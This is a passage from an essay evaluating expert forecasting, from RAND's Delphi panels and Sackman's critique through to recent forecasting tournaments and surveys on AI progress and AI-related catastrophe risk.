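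Panels outside RAND were optimistic too. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked people who had contributed to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Their disillusionment carries some weight because people tend to remember their past opinions as better than they were.

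### Wording, hindsight and fame

All of these scores depend on someone deciding what a forecast meant. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps a majority, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the exact date of something that would happen gradually. Weather forecasts, for example, have improved steadily for decades, so no particular year marks when they became reliable. A five-day forecast today is about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980.

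Mullins's researchers had a stranger version of this problem, because some forecasts seemed to predict things that already existed. The panel in the 1964 study predicted that soldiers in 1984 would carry light rocket weapons, but American troops had used the bazooka since 1942. The panel also predicted general immunisation against viruses and bacteria by 2000, but doctors had long been vaccinating people against particular diseases. The researchers assumed they were misreading the forecasts, and they probably were. The panel presumably had some better weapon in mind, but the researchers could only guess what it was.

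The automation panel's forecast about office work is ambiguous in another way. The panel expected computers to displace a quarter of the workforce by the later 1970s. American unemployment was about 6 per cent in 1979, so the forecast was wrong if "displace" means "put out of work". But it may have been much closer if the word includes people who moved to other jobs. One respondent objected at the time that the level of technology has no effect on the level of employment.

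Judges who know the outcome can also stretch a vague forecast to fit it. In an article for RAND, Bauman treats some of the odder predictions generously. She compares the forecast that people would record information directly on the brain to experiments on mice, and the forecast of animals bred for labour to navies' use of trained marine mammals to find mines. She does not score these as successes, but a judge as generous easily could. Hindsight can also make a forecast look too obvious to deserve credit. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely Kahn and Wiener's hundred items were, so we cannot tell which of their successes were surprising.

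The scored forecasts may also be unrepresentative. Researchers have gone back to very few of the many Delphi studies, and they tend to choose famous ones. A forecast may be famous because it was right, because it was absurd, or because its author was well known, as Herman Kahn was. The Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that paid for Mullins's study, selected the documents for their rigour and their relevance to its work. More than 40 per cent of the usable forecasts had outcomes that Mullins could not establish. We do not know whether the forgotten forecasts were more or less accurate than the scored ones.

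The panels also filtered their own lists before publishing them. The weapons panel proposed 58 developments and dropped 26 because a majority thought them infeasible or ineffective. If any of those 26 later became important, dropping it was among the panel's worst mistakes, but scoring only the published list would miss it. The list also leaves out developments that nobody on the panel thought of. That may be the more serious gap if the worst errors come from what forecasters leave out, as they did with the effects of nuclear weapons.

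### Specialists on proliferation and borders

Philip Tetlock's long project on expert judgement dealt mainly with forecasts of up to five years, but he also asked some experts to look further ahead. He avoided much of the trouble with vague wording by fixing the questions in advance and asking for probabilities. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

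The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. About 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years. The researchers counted forecasters as specialists if they had postgraduate training in the field and saw the subject as central to their work.

The specialists did better on nuclear proliferation. Their average squared error was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would get 0.25. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms, though they might be expected to exaggerate the danger they study. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of getting the bomb, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092).

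This study is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is thin. It included only 15 proliferation specialists, and the nuclear events that separated good forecasters from bad ones happened in three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Forecasters had about a minute for each country and could only answer in steps of 10 per cent, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and describe the study mainly as a reason to do better ones.

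They also found that most forecasters who put the five-year risk at 10 per cent or higher raised their estimate too little when extending it to 25 years, as though they had anchored on the five-year figure. A constant risk of 10 per cent every five years adds up to 41 per cent over 25 years. The proliferation specialists came closest to the correct figures.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists put it at 5 per cent within ten years and 11 per cent within 25, and the others at 13 and 18 per cent. Nobody used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. A single use before 2007 would have reversed the result, giving the specialists an average squared error of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues point out that experts who think a disaster less likely than other people do will always score worse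 if it happens. The two groups almost agreed on the chance within 100 years, at 40 and 42 per cent, but nobody can finally score those forecasts until 2097.

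## Was Sackman right to reject Delphi?

Most of the dates that Gordon and Helmer's Delphi panels had forecast were still in the future when RAND published Sackman's attack on the method in April 1974. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using Delphi in its usual form until experiments had shown that it worked. He allowed only that it might be useful for exploring a subject informally.

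Sackman's criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND, and the Air Force paid for it. His colleague Barry Boehm prompted the project because he thought an evaluation was long overdue. RAND staff argued over the draft in two seminars, and Peter Weiner, who took over responsibility for the project, insisted on a more balanced treatment. Sackman was still free to reach his own conclusions. He listed about 200 criticisms of Delphi and far fewer advantages, mainly that it was cheap, simple and popular.

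Sackman read about 150 of several hundred studies, concentrating on the main writings about the method. He did not claim to have covered its many applications, and he did not compare Delphi with other ways of forecasting, such as extending a trend. He wrote that most Delphi results were probably unreliable and invalid, but he described this conclusion as suggested and "not proven".

### Delphi as a psychological test

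Sackman judged Delphi by the American Psychological Association's 1966 standards for publishers of aptitude tests and similar questionnaires. These standards required publishers to show that a test was reliable, meaning that it gave similar results when repeated, and valid, meaning that its scores predicted what they were supposed to predict. Sackman found that Delphi researchers rarely reported margins of error, seldom explained how they had chosen their panels, and did not repeat a study later with a new panel.

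Under one of these standards, a publisher that recommends a test for long-term prediction but has only compared it with present-day measures must warn users that nobody knows how well it predicts. RAND's evidence for Delphi came from almanac questions and forecasts of a few months, so Sackman was right that forecasts for fifty years ahead needed the same warning.

The standards on sampling fit Delphi less well. A test publisher needs a representative sample because a child's score means little until we know how other children do. A Delphi organiser wants to learn about the world rather than the panel, so if only one person in the country understands Soviet steelmaking, the organiser should invite that person, however unrepresentative.

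Sackman also made a technical mistake that exaggerated the importance of unreliability. He wrote that a test cannot correlate more highly with an outside measure than it does with itself, but the limit is the square root of the test's correlation with itself. Suppose each score is a true value plus a random error, and the true values account for 49 per cent of the variation in scores. Two versions of the test then correlate at 0.49, because each has its own errors. An outside measure that matched the true values exactly would correlate with the scores at √0.49, or 0.70, because only the scores would contain errors. Dalkey had reported reliabilities of 0.4 to 0.6, which Sackman called marginal. They allow a correlation with the truth of up to 0.63 to 0.77, though the actual correlation could be much lower.

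### Do experts know better?

RAND's case for expert panels, as Gordon later summarised it, was that experts are more likely than other people to be right about questions in their field, particularly when they agree. Sackman disputed both claims. He argued first that experts forecast no better than informed laypeople.

For some of his evidence, Sackman asked graduate students in his course on computers and society to put the 1964 study's forecasts about automation and science in the order they expected them to happen. The typical rank correlation with the panel's order was about 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

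Sackman said that this was not a controlled experiment. The students answered about six years after the panel, so they knew more about what was coming, and he had not shuffled the list. A rank correlation also ignores the dates themselves, so a student who expected every development thirty years later than the panel did would still have had a correlation of 1.

A more basic problem is that agreement between students and experts doesn't show that either group was wrong. The students might have known enough to make good forecasts, or they might have shared the panel's mistakes. The panel's dates from the mid-1970s onwards were mostly too early, so the students who agreed with those dates were probably wrong too. Nobody could have learned this from the correlation between the two groups' forecasts.

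Sackman thought the most relevant study was one by Michael Bedford of Bell Canada. Bedford asked 26 experts in communications, consumer behaviour and related fields, and 25 housewives, about the future of communication services in the home, and found remarkably few differences between the two groups. Nobody checked either group's forecasts against what happened. The housewives also knew a good deal about which services a household would want. With groups this small, the comparison would miss a moderate difference of half a standard deviation on any one question about six times in ten.

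*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien 1978) collects more studies of this type. Rescher asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would change American values. Gordon Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences from the experts' answers. Jiri Nehnevajsa asked 900 students and 778 legislators in seven countries how they expected the Cold War to turn out, and found that the two groups' answers were highly correlated.

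In other studies that Sackman cited, researchers did compare the answers with outcomes. Kaplan and his colleagues did so in 1950. Robert Campbell tested Delphi against ordinary forecasting in business seminars, but one seminar had more professional experience than the other. Victor Zarnowitz compared eight sets of expert forecasts of American national output from 1953 to 1963 with a simple rule that output would grow by as much as it had the year before.

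| Comparison | Result | Did researchers check outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Better- and worse-informed forecasters (Kaplan) | 56% and 50% right | Yes |
| More and less experienced seminars (Campbell) | More experienced closer 20 times, less experienced 10, tied 2 | Yes |
| Expert forecasts and last year's growth (Zarnowitz) | Average error of $10 billion and $12 billion | Yes |
| Experts and housewives (Bedford) | Few differences | No |
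| Senior scientists and students (Welty) | No significant differences | No |
| Legislators and students (Nehnevajsa) | Mostly high correlations | No |
| The 1964 panel and students (Sackman) | Rank correlation of about 0.70 | No |

In the three comparisons that used outcomes, the people with more knowledge or experience did a little better than the alternative. Sackman discounted the first two because the differences were not statistically significant, and he called the experts in the third "effectively the same" as the simple rule. But a difference that is not significant in a small study may still be real. If experience had made no difference in Campbell's seminars, the more experienced seminar would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of winning at least 20 of the 30 decided comparisons. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because many of the economic indices rise and fall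 together.

Studies of self-confidence gave Sackman better support. Dalkey's students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were no more accurate than the whole group, and in Campbell's study confidence had almost no relation to accuracy. These results show that organisers cannot find the best forecasters by asking people how good they are, but not that knowledge is useless. OBrien also found one well-designed experiment, by Paul Nutt, in which experts produced considerably better health plans than consumers did, although the consumers' plans were more innovative.

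The charge that experts and laypeople are indistinguishable is therefore too strong, but experts had only a small advantage in these studies. Delphi's users had assumed, without testing, that the advantage was large. Tetlock's later results are consistent with this view, since specialists beat non-specialists at forecasting nuclear proliferation but not changes to borders.

### Does the median manufacture agreement?

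Sackman also argued that Delphi panels agree because the procedure pushes them to. He thought real consensus comes from people learning from one another's information and arguments. In a Delphi study, he wrote, the organisers effectively tell panel members the right answer by showing them the median. Members far from the median may have to justify their answers in writing, while those near it can usually move on. Anyone who holds out also risks putting the whole panel through another round of the same questionnaire.

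He compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room with a single fixed point of light, which seems to drift because there is nothing to compare its position with. People's estimates of the movement differed widely when they judged it on their own, but converged within about three sessions when they heard one another's estimates, although the light had not moved.

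The comparison shows that people's answers can converge even when nobody knows anything about the question, but Sherif's subjects had only one another's answers to guide them. Dalkey's students knew something about his questions, and feedback made their answers slightly more accurate, so it did more than produce conformity.

Sackman's other experimental example is weaker. In the 1930s, Douglas McGregor asked people to estimate how many members the American Communist Party would have in the following year. Among those given no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to a million. Of those shown the correct figures for earlier years, 83 per cent answered between 30,000 and 40,000. Of those shown the same figures multiplied by five, 76 per cent answered between 150,000 and 200,000. Sackman took this as a sign of how easily feedback can manipulate a group, but McGregor had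 given people false statistics, not other people's opinions, and it is reasonable to trust what look like official figures.

OBrien describes three experiments that provide better evidence for the charge. Researchers gave Delphi panels invented results from the first round, and in the second round the panels' average opinion moved towards them. This is close to a direct test, because the invented results contained no knowledge. The experiments also show that a dishonest organiser could steer a panel.

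Agreement can also grow because people drop out of the study. Suppose eight experts date an invention to 1975, 1980, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2010, 2030 and 2050. If the last three get tired of defending their answers and quit, the range shrinks from 75 years to 15, although nobody has changed their mind. Bedford found that the people who dropped out of his study were considerably more critical of it than those who stayed, and O'Brien mentions one Delphi study that lost about 80 per cent of its participants.

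A median can hide disagreement even when nobody drops out of the panel. If half a panel expects a working artificial heart in 1980 and the other half in 2000, the median is 1990, a date nobody expects. Derian and Morize studied a panel on the artificial heart and found that its members fell into groups, each with consistent opinions. They thought a decision-maker would learn more from the differences between researchers, clinicians and surgeons than from the average.

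Sackman was right that convergence among the experts' answers is not evidence of accuracy, but he went too far in attributing it entirely to suggestion.

### Who answers for an anonymous forecast?

Sackman wrote that everyone involved in a Delphi study has an excuse. The organiser only reports what the experts think, no expert has to defend the group's answer, and the client can say it followed the best advice available.

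Sackman's most serious example came from a 1973 article in *The New Yorker*. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was using Delphi to help the US government set a limit on workers' exposure to airborne asbestos. According to the article, every member of its health panel except Dr Selikoff had worked as a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or taken its money for research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the effects of asbestos when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

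The problem in this example was who was on the panel. A committee with the same members would probably have reached much the same conclusion in an open meeting. But anonymity can make a one-sided panel harder to notice, and Sackman found no Delphi study that described each panel member's training and experience. The organiser can fix this by publishing the members' names and financial interests without revealing who gave which answer.

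Anonymity may matter less than either side believed. OBrien counted 19 studies, from 1936 to 1974, that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones. Thirteen found no difference, and most of the other six found differences of little practical importance. This weakens both Dalkey's claim that anonymity frees people from pressure and the idea that it makes them careless. But these were ordinary questionnaires, and signing probably matters more to a colonel whose forecast contradicts a general's.

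Sackman could have made a stronger argument from Helmer and Rescher's own theory. They wanted to trust experts according to the accuracy of their past predictions. People outside a study can't build up that record if they don't know who predicted what. The organisers could keep the names privately and score each person as events happen, but this takes decades for long-range forecasts, and no Delphi organisation seems to have made a practice of it.

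### Inkblots of the future

Sackman compared Delphi questions to inkblot tests, because people can see whatever they like in them. He imagined asking a panel when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. An expert who thought of printed books would say the sixteenth century, one who thought of radio would say the 1920s, and one who thought of two-way computer services in homes across the industrial world would say after 2000.

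He also thought panel members answered too fast to think. When he took part in a Bell Canada study, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the organiser he had no confidence in his answers. In two other studies he had taken one to two minutes per question. This is one person's experience, but the Bell Canada organisers had said the questionnaire should take no more than an hour.

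Some Delphi questions are vague, but a careful organiser can avoid much of this. The 1951 panel had a precise question about 20-kiloton bombs and munitions production. In another study, two panels of experts separately dated the same 55 developments, and they agreed more closely than one would expect if the questions were as vague as inkblots. For developments expected before 1990, the standard deviation of the difference between the panels' medians was 3.54 years.

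Sackman concluded from this that a panel's median was uncertain by about 7 years in either direction. He overstated the uncertainty, because the difference between two panels includes the random errors of both. If the two panels had equally large random errors, each median had a standard deviation of 3.54/√2, or 2.5 years. The uncertainty was then about 5 years either way, which is still considerable for events expected within about twenty years. Comparing panels also misses any errors they share, since two panels with the same preconceptions could read a vague question in the same way and both be wrong.

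Sackman's last major charge was that nobody linked Delphi forecasts to outcomes. Joseph Martino, a leading writer on technological forecasting, had begun to compare old forecasts with what had happened, but he used expert opinion to decide whether they had come true. Sackman objected that this validated opinion with opinion. He thought most Delphi forecasts were too vague for anyone to measure their accuracy.

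Sackman was too pessimistic about whether Delphi forecasts could be checked. For most of the nineteen dated forecasts from the 1964 study that have now come due, it is fairly clear whether the development happened in time. But he was right to be suspicious of their accuracy. He also cited a Delphi forecast of the presidential election that Helmer published in 1952. Its seven panel members converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the winner, but Dwight Eisenhower won easily.

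### The defenders reply

Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. But OBrien notes that Helmer also accepted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and suggested questions for further research. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted much of a 1975 issue to replies.

The futurist Joseph Coates argued that Delphi's purpose was to bring out considered judgement, not to produce scientific data, so Sackman had applied the wrong standard. This is a fair defence of a study that helps a town discuss its priorities, but not of one that gives a 10 per cent chance of war or a date for fusion power, because readers will use those as predictions. Sackman had anticipated this reply. He accepted Delphi as brainstorming but objected when researchers published the results as the balanced opinion of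 experts.

Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor, but argued that critics should not blame a method for its bad applications. This answers much of Sackman's criticism of vague questions and missing statistics. It is less convincing against his points about the median, because even a well-run Delphi study shows participants the group's answer.

Linstone and Turoff, who edited the main collection of work on Delphi in 1975, conceded more. They called Delphi more of an art than a science and wrote that its growth seemed out of proportion to the small number of controlled experiments. They warned that organisers who ignore disagreement may drive dissenters away and produce an artificial consensus, which is very close to Sackman's complaint. Linstone closed the book with a checklist of eight pitfalls:

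- discounting the future
- the urge to predict
- the urge to simplify
- illusory expertise
- sloppy execution
- optimism or pessimism bias
- overselling
- deception

At least four of these, illusory expertise, sloppy execution, overselling and deception, match Sackman's charges. The editors disagreed with him mainly about what to do, as they wanted people to design better Delphi studies and he wanted people to stop running them. They also argued that some supposed faults, such as a bad panel or a dishonest organiser, can spoil any committee or report. This is true, but it only shows that Delphi is no worse than a committee in these respects.

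### Tests against other methods

Whether to use Delphi depends partly on the alternatives, but Sackman left out that comparison, apart from a few experiments on Delphi and face-to-face groups that he treated unevenly. He dismissed Campbell's result, which favoured Delphi, on the reasonable grounds that the discussion groups had no leaders and had to follow a rigid timetable. But he also reported that face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi groups in J. A. Farquhar's study of software costs, although OBrien says the difference was not statistically significant. When statistically insignificant differences favoured experts, Sackman had treated them as no difference.

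The other early experiments had mixed results. OBrien describes one in which Delphi was more accurate than a committee and another in which it produced more and better ideas than a meeting. In a third, Delphi produced the lowest-quality solutions of the three methods compared. OBrien concluded that after a quarter of a century, Delphi was still unproven.

Klaus Brockhoff's experiment, reported in Linstone and Turoff's collection, tested Delphi on both factual questions and forecasts. People who worked in banking answered questions in four Delphi groups, which used computer terminals, and four ordinary discussion groups. The Delphi groups had smaller errors on factual questions by the third round, but the discussion groups did better on short-term forecasts, with a typical error of about 16 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for Delphi. There were few groups and some participants dropped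 out, so the difference might not hold up in a larger study. But it is a reason not to assume that success with almanac questions carries over to forecasts.

Brockhoff also found that the Delphi groups kept converging after they had stopped improving. In every group, the answers to at least 80 per cent of the questions were closer together after five rounds than after one. The best answers had usually appeared by the third round, and later rounds sometimes made the answers worse.

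*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) is the most useful summary of later experiments. In studies that compared Delphi with a simple average of separate answers, Delphi did better in 12 and worse in 2. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in 5 and worse in 1. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured ways of running a group.

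If Delphi were no better than a simple average, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1 per cent of the time. The result for discussion groups is much less certain, since Delphi would win at least 5 of 6 decided comparisons about 11 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good. Counting wins also doesn't measure their size, and the gains in Dalkey's experiments were very small.

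The 12-to-2 result is still the best answer to Sackman. A simple average of separate answers is roughly what a Delphi study has after its first round. If later rounds only made people conform, they should not have made the group more accurate. But Delphi showed no advantage over other structured methods, which suggests that it has no special merit and that the benefit comes from using some sensible procedure instead of an unstructured meeting.

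These experiments may not be a fair test of Delphi as its inventors intended it. *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* (1991) argues that the typical laboratory version differs from the original in important ways, and Rowe and Wright make the same point. Experimenters often did not control how expert the panel was or what kind of feedback it received. Rowe and Wright thought a Delphi study run to ideal specifications might do better, but Dalkey found that exchanging reasons did not help his groups, which is some evidence against this.

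### When nobody can score the answer

Delphi is still in use despite Sackman's attack. Khodyakov (2023), a RAND researcher, describes it as best practice for putting numbers on a group's judgements, and says that people often use expert consensus as a substitute for evidence when there is none. But the experiments that support Delphi all used questions whose answers the researchers could find out, so they provide the least support for using it when there is no evidence, which is when people most want to use it.

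Sackman's recommendation, applied strictly, would have ruled out every method of estimating the risk of nuclear war. He wanted organisations to replace Delphi with rigorous questionnaires designed by trained social scientists. They could have written clearer questions, but they could not have validated the answers without outcomes to check them against. A government deciding in 1964 whether to build shelters would have received no estimate of the risk of war.

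It makes more sense to keep asking the experts but interpret their answers differently. When nobody can check a forecast, a narrower range of answers in later rounds should not make anyone more confident in it. An organiser can use those rounds to find misunderstandings of the wording and collect arguments, and should publish every member's first answer next to the final median.

The choice of panel also matters more for forecasts of war than for forecasts of steel prices, because next year's prices can reveal a steel panel's bias, while nothing comparable happens to a panel on the risk of war. Bedford's proposed replacement for Delphi would help. He wanted to question teams with contrasting outlooks and pass their arguments back and forth, without pressing them to agree. Suppose a team of strategists put the chance of war within ten years at 3 per cent and a team of disarmament campaigners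 put it at 30 per cent. A combined panel might report 10 per cent, and a minister would not learn that the answer depended mostly on which kind of person RAND had invited.

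## How is AI risk forecast today, and do the old faults recur?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that Philip Tetlock helped to found, set up something close to the contest between outlooks that Bedford had wanted. It invited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting short-range questions.

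*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months. Participants forecast alone, then in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, then in a team that mixed the two, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to pay a prize, so on such questions participants earned rewards for predicting what other participants would answer. This encourages effort but does not penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

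### Two groups that did not converge

After four months of debate, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent. Neither group had changed the other's estimates much.

The institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical, and had them argue for eight weeks (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. On a logarithmic scale the gap shrank by about 7 per cent, whereas the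 spread of the 1951 bombing panel had shrunk by about five sixths.

The two sides still disagreed after months of exchanging arguments, so the main fault that Sackman found in Delphi, agreement that the procedure itself produces, has not recurred here. But by then they had much the same information, so they cannot both be well calibrated on questions like this one, and the debate did not reveal which side was wrong.

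### What the first outcomes revealed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the progress AI systems actually made on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school pupils) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
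| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave them would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models was behind all four, so they are closer to one result than to four, and any one alone favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

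The experts did not have this advantage on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate when a technology sped up and less accurate when it stalled, much as RAND's space panel was after Apollo.

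Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast, as Dalkey would have expected, but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Helmer and Rescher would have wanted to use these results to decide whose view of extinction to trust. When the institute tried this, it found that participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The institute can check again in 2030, when the next batch of questions resolves.

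### How much the wording matters

The largest surveys ask AI researchers themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. A typical respondent took about 16 minutes to complete it.

The survey asked about extinction in three ways, each with a different random group. One group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. Another estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent and their mean 19.4 per cent. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause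 that outcome. The difference between the means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Answers about timing depended even more on how the question was asked. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 17 years. Those who were given a year and asked for a probability gave answers that implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047. But when the survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also derive a timeline from respondents' estimates of how far their own fields had already come, which gives 19 years.

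Some critics suspect that people who put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent mean something far smaller. An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute gives evidence that this is true of the general public. College graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower than those who had not. AI researchers are more used to small numbers, but nobody seems to have run the same test on them.

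Grace's *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, argues that worried researchers did not push up the result by answering more often. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part, but the invitation mentioned the future of AI progress and not its risks. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines also had a median of 5 per cent. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also suggests that 5 per cent may be the number people give when they think a danger is small but real and have not studied it. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects had a median of 9 per cent.

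The institute has also had trouble with wording in its newest survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first rounds, with 339 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The report treated the answers as probabilities, and so gave the chance of rapid progress as 23 per cent. But a forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the panel to exaggerate, would answer about 20 per cent for rapid progress while thinking it had no chance. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

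Other questions are precise, but opinion decides the outcome. LEAP counts artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has. The 2022 tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about AI, would say by 2030 that AGI had arrived. Sackman criticized Martino for validating opinion with opinion, and the same criticism applies here, though stating a rule for settling a question is better than leaving it open, as RAND often did.

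LEAP's best questions can be settled without a judge. One, from spring 2026, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

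### A forecast that came due early

The forecasters' most striking miss was in mathematics. People had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Three groups forecast when AI would solve another.

| Forecast | What AI had to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans" | Even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050 |
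| Metaculus, a forecasting site, question opened October 2024 | Solve a Millennium Prize problem independently and have the proof in a peer-reviewed journal | Median December 2035 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Solve one or substantially help to | 60% by 2040 |

The second row warrants caution because only 17 people had contributed to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). The LEAP question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

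On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the check the next day. The announcement came three years after the survey, whose forecast was 27 years.

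Alpöge's proof may not strictly satisfy the survey's wording, because a human contributed. According to Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. A result from ten weeks earlier fits better. On 8 September an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked on it at once for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

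Even here there is a dispute about human input. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's software among other tools. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models. The survey only ruled out human help after the system had been given the problem, so the result probably counts. The LEAP wording, which allows human help, clearly covers both proofs. The Metaculus question still depends on journal publication.

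An event that comes before its median date does not by itself discredit a forecast. If the chance is the same every year, an even chance within 27 years implies about 7 per cent within the first three. On the same assumption, LEAP's 60 per cent by 2040 implies about 6 per cent within a year, the time the Navier–Stokes proof took. Neither forecast ruled out an early proof, but the four misses in the 2022 tournament also came from expecting machine advances too late. The RAND panels of 1964 mostly made the opposite error.

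One group that expected rapid progress did better, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a public survey whose respondents typically expected AI to surpass people at every mental task by 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents' forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

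Forecasters link faster AI progress to a higher risk of catastrophe, although faster progress than expected does not directly show that their estimates are too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and now thinks rapid progress more likely than before should raise their overall estimate.

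### Risks built up from parts

Some researchers now estimate risk as the Sandia engineers did, by breaking an event into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A Delphi panel of security specialists judged how these quantities would change for AI systems with given scores on hacking tests. The researchers also asked language models to act as experts and combined all the answers by simulation.

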